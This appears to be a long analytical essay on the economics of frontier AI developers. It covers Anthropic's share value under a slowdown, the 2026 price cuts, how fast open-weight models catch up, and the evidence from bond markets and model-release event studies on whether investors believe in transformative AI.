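Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI companies should slow down. In a September essay, he wrote that even "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR found that Anthropic's own progress was accelerating. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

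In the model, a joint slowdown that delayed AGI by two years would reduce the value of a share from $83 to about $65. If Anthropic slowed down alone and rivals used the time to take half of its gains from AGI, the value would fall to about $38. Shareholders therefore have a strong financial reason to prefer an industry agreement to a unilateral pause.

A slowdown could also make the shares more valuable by reducing the risk that they become worthless. At a 15% discount rate, a two-year delay cuts the value of the AGI cases by 24%. The delay would make up for that loss only if it removed at least a 24% chance that shareholders would lose everything in those cases. The loss might be smaller if Anthropic could move computing from research to customers, who have been short of it. The 24% threshold covers only the value of the shares. Shareholders who also value their own survival should accept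 a delay that removes a much smaller risk of extinction.

Public shareholders would have little influence over the decision. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single share, an arrangement that the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticises. Anyone who bought at $83 therefore accepted that the founders could delay the profits on which much of that price may depend.

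## DeepSeek and the price cuts of 2026: can the leaders keep charging?

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $590 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any US company. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that R1 cost about a thirtieth as much. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips and could not charge much for models that others could copy so cheaply. The fear about chips proved wrong, but the one about prices is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI and Anthropic cut theirs sharply in 2026.

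### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's estimate that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million alarmed investors. DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier in its technical report on V3, which it later developed into R1. Training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. American developers were spending billions of dollars a year, so they appeared to be wasting most of it.

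But the $5.6 million covered only V3's official training. The technical report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the further training that produced R1, and the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months. At roughly $30,000 each, they would have cost about $61 million to buy, 11 times the published figure. Investors who compared the $5.6 million with an American developer's annual budget were comparing the cost of one training run with a whole company's spending.

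V3 was still impressively efficient. It scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's composite of benchmarks, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

Demand for chips kept rising. Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025 and about $216 billion the year after, and its shares reached a record high by the end of June 2025. Capital expenditure by the four cloud giants rose by well over half in 2025. Developers used more efficient methods to train better models and serve more customers, instead of buying fewer chips.

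### How far prices fell in 2026

Developers charge business customers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They set separate prices for input, output and cache reads, in which a model reuses text it has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. The table gives these three prices in dollars per million tokens, taken from the timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

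| Date in 2026 | Change | Before (input / output / cache) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model | 1.00 / 6.00 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | 5.00 / 30.00 / 0.50 | 4.00 / 20.00 / 0.40 |
| 1 September | Anthropic follows Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 | 10.00 / 50.00 / 1.00 | 10.00 / 50.00 / 0.25 |
| 22 September | Anthropic follows Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 | 5.00 / 25.00 / 0.50 | 4.00 / 20.00 / 0.20 |
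| 22 September | OpenAI follows GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol | 4.00 / 20.00 / 0.40 | 2.00 / 10.00 / 0.20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI follows GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 / 10.00 / 0.20 | 2.00 / 10.00 / 0.10 |

The 80% cut in July applied only to OpenAI's small model. NDTV's *OpenAI Cuts AI Model Prices By Up To 80%* reports that the flagship's price stayed the same and that OpenAI attributed the cuts partly to greater efficiency. By the end of September, though, the Sol line cost less than in June, by 60% for input, 67% for output and 80% for cache reads. Nolan (2026) noted in *What AI slowdown?* that the two companies' releases on 22 September came within hours of each other.

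List prices are a poor guide to a customer's bill. Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of the tokens coding agents use, and concludes that Fable 5.1's lower cache price alone made it 70% to 75% cheaper. Anthropic estimates a saving of about 25% for typical workloads, according to Tom's Hardware. Woolf's figure for the saving is probably too high, because output costs far more per token than cache reads. If 97% of tokens were cache reads, 2.5% new input and 0.5% output, the bill would fall by about half.

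Other measures answer different questions:

| Measure | What it tracks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel's price per token | Total spending divided by total tokens, whichever models customers choose | Down 57% from April 2026 by the October report |
| Ramp's price per token | The same average for American businesses that use Ramp's payment services | Down 21% in October 2026 |
| Silicon Data's index | Customers' costs for models from the leading US developers | Down almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July 2026 |
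| Morningstar's price series | The price of processing text with AI | Down 97% from the end of 2024 to autumn 2026 |

Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that connects applications to many developers' models. The gateway's average cost per token can fall even if no developer cuts prices, because customers can switch to cheaper models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the average fell 13.6% in July but would have been almost flat if customers had kept using the same mix of models. The Ramp figure comes from Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), the index from Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, and the Morningstar figure from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

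These measures don't capture the cost of finishing a task, because a model with expensive tokens may need fewer attempts. In tests that Realtid describes, Claude Opus 5 on a medium setting matched the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its highest setting, at about the same cost per task. The gap between American and Chinese token prices therefore exaggerates what a customer would save by switching.

### How quickly rivals catch up

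Many of the cheapest rivals are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It combines many benchmarks into one capability index. To measure the lag on each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

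This test is lenient because Epoch resamples the benchmark scores many times and treats the open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the older leader's, the lag is six months. The real lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. Epoch later found lags of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning.

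The lag between closed and open models has not shrunk. By the lenient test, it averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. So the leaders are advancing about as fast as open models catch up. They nearly always have a better closed model to sell, but a cheap model matches each one within a few months.

Other closed developers catch up sooner. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that a frontier model stays in first place for about 41 days. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on a rating based on blind votes between pairs of answers. At that gap, voters would prefer the top company's model to the fourth's only 53% of the time.

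### Most of the traffic, less of the money

Open models have gained traffic much faster than revenue. The first three rows below use Vercel's July data, as reported in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The last row uses Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Vercel calculates spending at list prices, so its figures do not reflect discounts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

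| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Open price per token as a share of the closed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | At most 10% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 17% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| September | 71% | 23% | 12% |

Closed models still cost about eight times as much per token as open models in September, so the customers who paid for them must have seen some advantage in them. In July Anthropic received 65% of spending with 30% of tokens, and Vercel concluded that price competition was confined to "the part of the market with the least money in it."

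That conclusion did not hold for long. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*, Anthropic's share of spending in Vercel's November report was about 32%, half its December level, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to 15%. Anthropic's share was still 64% in August, so nearly all of the drop came in the autumn. Anthropic's own price cuts account for part of the drop.

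Vercel's customers are unusual because they can change models by editing one line of code. Anthropic's total revenue was still growing in October. But Vercel's figures may be an early sign of what other customers will do when switching becomes as easy for them.

### What a few months' lead is worth

A developer can charge far more than its costs only while few rivals can match its model. Suppose a model costs *D* to develop and customers use it for *L* months. It earns a margin of *m* a month for the *T* months in which it leads, and *f* a month after that. Then:

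Profit = mT + f(L − T) − D

Anthropic's accounts give a realistic value for the margin. Serving its models cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion revenue. Partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents, leaving 66 cents. A year earlier, the same costs left only 2 cents.

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop, stays in use for a year, and brings in $1 billion a month while it leads, with a margin of $660 million a month. When rivals catch up, the price may fall until the margin is zero, or the price may only halve. If the price halves while usage stays the same, and partner fees and marketing shrink with revenue, the margin falls to $255 million a month.

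| Months in the lead | Margin earned in the lead | Profit if the later margin is zero | Profit if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.64bn | −$2.36bn | −$0.32bn |
| 8 | $5.28bn | $0.28bn | $1.30bn |
| 12 | $7.92bn | $2.92bn | $2.92bn |

The model breaks even after 7.6 months in the lead if its margin then falls to zero, or after 4.8 months if its price only halves. Replacing it every four months would keep the developer ahead all year, but the developer would earn $7.9 billion that year and spend $15 billion on development.

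Anthropic passed that test in the first half of 2026, at least before salaries. It had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, and spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. But this comparison makes its finances look stronger than they are, because the models it was selling came partly from earlier and much smaller budgets. It spent only about $1.2 billion on the same work in the first half of 2025, so it has to recover roughly five times as much from its next models.

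If Anthropic had charged half as much for the same usage, it would have had only $4.2 billion left, enough to serve its customers but not to pay for its research. Usage would have had to be 2.6 times as high to make up the difference. Price cuts that follow lower costs do less damage, and Anthropic says it made its September cuts "while preserving our margins."

Yeni Şafak, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter. Without them, Anthropic would have kept some of that revenue, because some customers would have used its older models, but many would have left. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* puts the half-life of a model on Vercel's gateway at about six weeks. Within a month of a model's peak, three-quarters of the teams using it had moved to another, and six in ten of those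 that moved chose a different developer.

### The case for lasting profits

The shortage of computing is currently the leaders' best protection. A rival with an equally good model can't take many customers if it has no chips to serve them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more computing than it had. A company that can't meet demand has little reason to cut its prices.

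OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices even during the shortage. Efficiency partly explains this, because a model that needs less computing lets the same chips serve more people. Competition probably explains the rest. OpenAI's chart, reproduced by Woolf, shows that without the 80% price cut, its small model would have been worse value per task than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

Customers pay more for better models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models at Vercel. For a company whose engineers cost hundreds of dollars an hour, avoiding one serious mistake can be worth the higher price.

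Integration may keep customers from leaving. A company that has built Claude into its testing, security checks and legal compliance has to redo that work if it switches. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months but switching costs do not. But many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, which also sell rival models and collected about 16 cents of each dollar.

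Export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks, until 1 July 2026. When it returned, usage on Vercel's gateway went back almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. This is rough evidence of strong demand for the most capable model but little customer loyalty to it.

AI-accelerated research could also protect a leader, but only if its rivals' research speeds up less.

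The last argument is that customers buy more as the price falls. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said total spending on AI would not shrink even after a 90% price cut if usage kept growing at its current pace. In July, Vercel's customers used 59% more tokens and spent 37% more. By October the effect was much weaker. Ramp's average price fell 21% and spending rose 1.65%, which implies about 29% more tokens, barely enough to offset the lower price. Spending on OpenAI grew 2.1% and spending on Anthropic grew 0.5%.

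Even if Khan is right, steady spending protects chip makers more than developers. If the price per token fell 90% and usage rose tenfold, revenue would stay the same, but serving costs that had taken 15 cents of each dollar of revenue would take $1.50 unless the cost per token also fell. To keep its old margin, the developer would have to cut that cost by 90%.

### The case for commoditisation

Imitators spend less than the companies they follow. They can read published research, hire experienced staff and train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. In the example above, a follower that spent $1 billion instead of $5 billion could sell as much as the leader at half the price and recover its costs in about four months. The leader would still have most of its $5 billion to recover.

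Developers of open models are also moving into work that customers pay more for. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 took a significant share of traffic on Vercel's gateway in July, at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token. The two models accounted for nearly all of the growth in open models' share of spending that month. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

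When several leaders are nearly equal, any one of them can start a price war. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra, at the same input and output prices. In the first 12 days, Astra accounted for 7.7% of Vercel's spending and Fable 5.1 for 3.7%. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI halved the price of its Sol line. Anthropic can hold its prices only if its customers think its models are clearly better, and they reconsider that every few weeks.

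Customers can also switch to a cheaper model from the same developer. In August, nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic kept the business of the teams that moved to Opus 5, but at about half the price per token.

On balance, the evidence suggests that any given level of capability becomes a commodity, usually within a year. The leaders can still charge extra for their newest models, but to keep doing so they have to pay for a new one every few months. Their high margins in early 2026 are weak evidence that they can keep this up, because computing was scarce and they had only begun to pay for the next generation.

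### How AGI could reward its users more than its makers

AGI would not end this competition. Suppose an AGI does legal work worth $100,000 to a law firm and uses $2,000 of computing. The gain is $98,000 whichever company supplies the AGI, but competition determines how that gain is split between the supplier and the law firm. The prices below are illustrative.

| Market | Price | Developer's gain | Chip owner's extra gain | Law firm's gain |
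|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer has AGI | $60,000 | $58,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Four have it, and chips are plentiful | $3,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $97,000 |
| Four have it, and chips are scarce | $30,000 | $2,000 | $26,000 | $70,000 |

In the second case, the developer keeps only about 1% of the gain, even though AGI may have arrived on time. The law firm may not keep its share for long either, because its competitors can buy the same AI and lower their fees.

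In the third case, a developer with a long-term contract that fixed its computing cost at $2,000 before the shortage would keep the $26,000 that would otherwise go to the chip owner. In the second case, the same contract would be a burden because rivals could rent newer chips for less. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of payments, in effect betting that computing will stay scarce.

The first company to build AGI could keep charging a premium if its system improved itself so quickly that nobody else caught up, or if governments stopped others from building one. Otherwise the premium would probably be brief. Rivals have matched each recent model within months, and if anyone could rent the AGI, they could use it to help with their research.

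## What bond markets say about belief in transformative AI

Government bonds are useful for studying what investors expect from AI because they have little direct connection with it. An AI developer's share price depends partly on how much that developer can charge, whereas the US Treasury owes its lenders the same sum whichever developer succeeds. But the interest rate lenders demand depends on how rich they expect to be when the Treasury repays them, and on whether they expect to be alive. If investors thought transformative AI was close, long-term interest rates should reflect it.

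The relevant rate is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The Treasury sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a fairly direct measure of the real rate. The yield on an ordinary Treasury bond also includes the inflation that investors expect.

### How growth and extinction affect interest rates

People can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. If lending is the better choice, they lend more and the interest rate falls. The reverse happens if spending is better. The rate settles where the last dollar lent is worth as much to them as the last dollar spent.

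Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth C^−γ to someone whose yearly consumption is C. Here γ, called risk aversion, measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.

A dollar lent at a rate r grows to e^r after a year. She values next year's money less because she is impatient, at a rate ρ, and because there is a yearly chance δ that nobody will be alive to spend it. The two choices are equally good when:

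C₀^−γ = e^r × e^−ρ × e^−δ × E[C₁^−γ]

C₀ is her consumption this year, C₁ is her consumption next year, and E means the average over everything that might happen if she survives. Dividing both sides by C₀^−γ gives:

1 = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^−γ]

If the growth of her consumption, measured in logarithms, follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ, the last term equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms and solving for r gives:

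r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Uncertainty lowers the rate because people who are unsure of their future income save more, which economists call precautionary saving. They save more because a bad year raises the value of an extra dollar by more than an equally good year reduces it. The table uses ρ = 1% and γ = 2.

| Belief | Growth (g) | Yearly extinction risk (δ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Real interest rate |
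|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Faster growth | 5% | 0% | 2% | 10.9% |
| Danger of extinction | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7.9% |
| Ordinary growth, but very uncertain | 2% | 0% | 10% | 3.0% |

Optimists and pessimists about AI should therefore push interest rates in the same direction, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call the extreme cases "bliss" and "doom" in *Pricing Transformative AI*. An extra dollar is worth nothing in either case, so bond yields cannot show which one investors expect. In the formula, δ can stand for the yearly chance of either.

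### The argument from low interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 essay. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and no uncertainty, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would lift the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. But the 30-year real yield in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero earlier that year. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or bond investors were making an enormous mistake.

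The argument holds even if investors are uncertain about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's yearly probabilities that it would arrive, which start at 2% and rise to 4%. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. On those assumptions, the 30-year real rate should have been 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrived. The next table shows how the difference changes with the forecast.

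| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032, with the same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterwards | 13.0 points |

The split between growth and extinction has little effect on the 30-year rate. Moving the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raised it only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

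A simpler calculation almost reproduces the last row. If AI makes an extra dollar nearly worthless, a bond is useful to its owner only if it pays before AI arrives. A 50% chance of arrival within five years is equivalent to a constant rate of about 13.9% a year, which enters δ directly. But that result assumes the same rate for 30 years, which makes AI about 98% likely to arrive by the end of that period. An investor who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, but otherwise expects it to take decades, would demand at most 2.3 percentage points more yield on a 30-year bond. Low yields are therefore strong evidence against widespread confidence that AI will arrive early, but much weaker evidence against divided opinion.

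### Do real rates follow growth?

The theory depends on interest rates responding to expected growth. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and found that higher real yields went with faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. By the same relationship, America's 10-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 pointed to growth of 2.6% a year, far below an AI-driven growth explosion.

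The data cover only a few decades, and the periods overlap. Growth and interest rates both fell over that time, so many apparently separate observations could reflect one long decline. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tried to address this by adding real interest rates calculated from professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They also compared changes in expected growth with changes in rates, and used surprises about the value of new patents as news about growth. The link between growth and interest rates held in each case.

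Evidence on how people would behave if they expected extinction is necessarily indirect, so the 2023 essay relies on studies of how individuals behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though the people studied were not expecting human extinction.

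The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, keeps the main claim. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) summarise it as arguing that either rapid growth or existential risk would raise long-term real rates. The paper also allows for exceptions, such as when greater uncertainty makes people save more, or when growth brings new goods rather than more of the old ones. If AI might produce a treatment that adds 30 healthy years to a person's life, for example, money could be worth more after AI arrives, and people might save to buy the treatment. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

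By May 2026 the 30-year real yield had reached 2.7%, up 1.1 percentage points since the end of 2022. The 2023 model predicts an increase of that size if investors go from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. But the model also gives a yield of almost exactly 2.7% if transformative AI never arrives. Yields can also rise for other reasons. Chow and colleagues attributed the two-point rise during 2022 mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

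Professional investors disagree about how much of today's yield is due to AI. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) takes high long-term yields as a sign that the market expects AI to support faster growth. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI may lower real rates over the medium term, because people will save more as a precaution and expect healthier public finances. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not appeared in interest rates.

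### Could anyone profit from correcting the mistake?

An investor who thinks yields are too low can sell borrowed bonds and buy them back for less if yields rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise would take about $1 trillion off the value of long-term US government debt. They argued that low yields were informative because, with so much money to be made, investors who knew better would already have placed the bet.

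Critics replied that someone who expects transformative AI has no use for the winnings from a bet on it. Suppose a bet pays $100 the day after AI arrives. Whoever owns it then is either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. Nobody would want to buy it from them the day before, so it is also worthless two days before, and so on back to the present. The bet pays off in time to be useful only if yields rise before AI arrives, which requires other people to change their minds and save less. The richest believers could not raise yields alone by spending more, because the world's savings are too large. One critic estimated that tens of millions of people would have to save less.

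Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argued that yields could rise long before AI arrived, as evidence accumulated, and that the bet would fail only if AI took over almost overnight, before investors noticed. They also pointed out that a borrower can gain even if the market never corrects itself. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average. But this doesn't show that believers would correct the price, because one person's borrowing will not move the market interest rate.

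Another reply is that money may keep its value after AGI. Property rights might survive, and people might still compete for land or influence. Investors who think so have good reason to bet on AI now. But that belief also weakens the link between AI and interest rates that the original argument relies on, because people have less reason to stop saving if an extra dollar will still be worth a lot after AGI.

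Yields are still informative despite this objection, but long-term real rates are closer to a survey of savers, weighted by wealth, than to the judgement of the best-informed investors. A small group with excellent information could move the price of a single share more easily than it could change the world's demand for savings.

Investors who believed in transformative AI would also have done better buying shares such as Nvidia's than betting against bonds. The rise in real yields between the end of 2022 and May 2026 would have cut the price of an inflation-linked bond with 20 years to run by about 20%, before interest. Nvidia's shares rose roughly tenfold in the first two years of that period.

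### A fund that bets on short timelines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in 2024, arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and then founded a hedge fund of the same name. The fund bet mainly on shares, although he knew the argument about interest rates well. He had written on the economics of existential risk and is the first person Chow and colleagues thank in their 2023 essay.

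The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. It bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, held stakes in a few start-ups, including Anthropic, and planned smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. Its quarterly filings for 2025 listed positions in Intel, CoreWeave and Core Scientific, a company that hosts data centres. In the first half of 2025 it gained 47% after fees, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned about 6%.

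That result shows that an investor with short timelines could make money well before AGI, which contradicts the claim that such beliefs cannot be traded. It is poor evidence that the timelines are right, because the same holdings would have gained from a shortage of chips and electricity even if AGI were 20 years away, and half a year is a short test of any strategy. The filings are also incomplete. They cover American-listed shares and options but not short sales of shares or bets against government bonds.

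### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so economists have looked for clearer evidence in how yields move when news about AI arrives. The fullest study so far is the July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), which covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Treasury yields fell around those dates by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

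Plenty of other news moves bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be due to chance. In a permutation test, they replaced the real release dates 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years, and counted how often yields changed as much around the random dates. This test assumes that developers do not time their releases in response to each other. In a time-shift test, they avoided that assumption by keeping the release dates in their original sequence and shifting the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days.

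They also sorted the releases by how forecasts moved on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives p-values, adjusted because the study tested many kinds of bond. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held.

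| Releases | Trading days before and after | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AGI forecasts forward | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought AGI forecasts forward | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AGI forecasts back | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that pushed AGI forecasts back | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

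The evidence is good for the shorter period and the encouraging releases, but weaker elsewhere. In a third test, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For 20-year Treasuries over the shorter period, the correlation was 0.59, so yields tended to fall most for the releases that most shortened the forecast time to AGI. Over the longer period, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

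The falls stayed much the same when any single date was dropped, including the one in March 2023 when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping two or three dates could make the falls statistically insignificant, but did not change their direction. For long-term bonds, the falls around encouraging releases were large compared with those around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions.

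### Why the fall is a puzzle

Yields fell after news that AGI was closer. According to the formula, they should have risen, because such news means faster growth, a greater danger of extinction, or both.

Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if the formula is right and γ is 2, the average fall in yields around a release could be explained by investors expecting growth to be 0.049 percentage points a year lower, or by their believing the yearly chance of doom or bliss to be 0.098 percentage points lower. The change in growth is half as large because the formula multiplies growth by γ. Changes in uncertainty seemed to play little part. A change in the probability of doom or bliss can't explain everything, because it would affect ordinary Treasuries and TIPS of the same maturity equally, and the prices of ordinary long-term Treasuries rose relative to TIPS. This suggests that investors also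 expected less inflation.

The changes are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth rate. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 points, so investors must have put it at 2.9% or more to begin with. A 2.9% yearly chance adds up to about 58% over 30 years, which is inconsistent with a real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022. And if new models reliably lowered yields, traders should have learned to buy bonds before each release, which would have made the pattern disappear.

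Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No" when the earlier results came out. The 2026 revision supports a different answer. Investors seem to react to AI as something that affects the whole economy, but the direction of their reaction does not show whether they expect more growth or less.

### Unequal gains, excess saving and safer public finances

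One explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds do not expect to share in AI's gains. If ρ = 1% and γ = 2, as before, and we ignore uncertainty, a worker who expects AI to reduce her consumption by 1% a year would lend at a real rate as low as −1%. A shareholder who expects his consumption to grow by 10% a year would lend only at 21% or more, and would want to borrow at any lower rate. If he could borrow freely against his future wealth, he would push the interest rate up. If lenders won't accept his expected gains as collateral, workers who expect losses may set the rate instead.

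Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents the abstract of work by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors require on shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. Chow and colleagues had argued in 2023 that inequality would matter less than it does in Maresca's model, because wealthy people have more influence on asset prices and would want to spend their gains early. They disagree mainly about whether people who gain from AI can borrow against wealth they do not have yet. The companies in earlier sections are borrowing a great deal, but they usually need an existing business, a strong customer or a guarantor to do it cheaply.

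A second explanation depends on how much rich people save. Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) assumes that AI's gains go mostly to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Their extra saving lowers the return that investors require. This explanation is more optimistic because it does not require anyone to expect lower consumption. But in what appears to be a later version of the paper, real rates rise during the transition, as owners postpone consumption to pay for new capital, and end up lower only afterwards. That version is less consistent with a fall in bond yields, particularly for shorter-term bonds.

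A third explanation is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) estimates that tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy. If output were 20% higher, revenue would be about 21.5% higher. Holders of Treasuries would then have less reason to fear default or other losses, and would accept lower yields even while expecting faster growth. If growth were two percentage points higher for 30 years and annual deficits did not change, debt that would otherwise be 120% of GDP would be about 65%.

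Andrews and Farboodi could test this explanation more directly than the others, and they found little support for it. If Treasuries had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around encouraging releases, but its price mostly moved as usual. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened, but it did not. Neither test is decisive, because AI news can also change the risk of lending to companies.

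None of these explanations accounts for yields falling after encouraging releases but not rising after disappointing ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI would exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date of general AI, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. The suggestion is reasonable, but nearly all the movement in this probability came in 2022 and 2023, because it was already above 95% by late 2023.

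### Open models move yields the other way

The pattern becomes harder to explain once the sample includes open-weight models. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, 23 open and 24 closed. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

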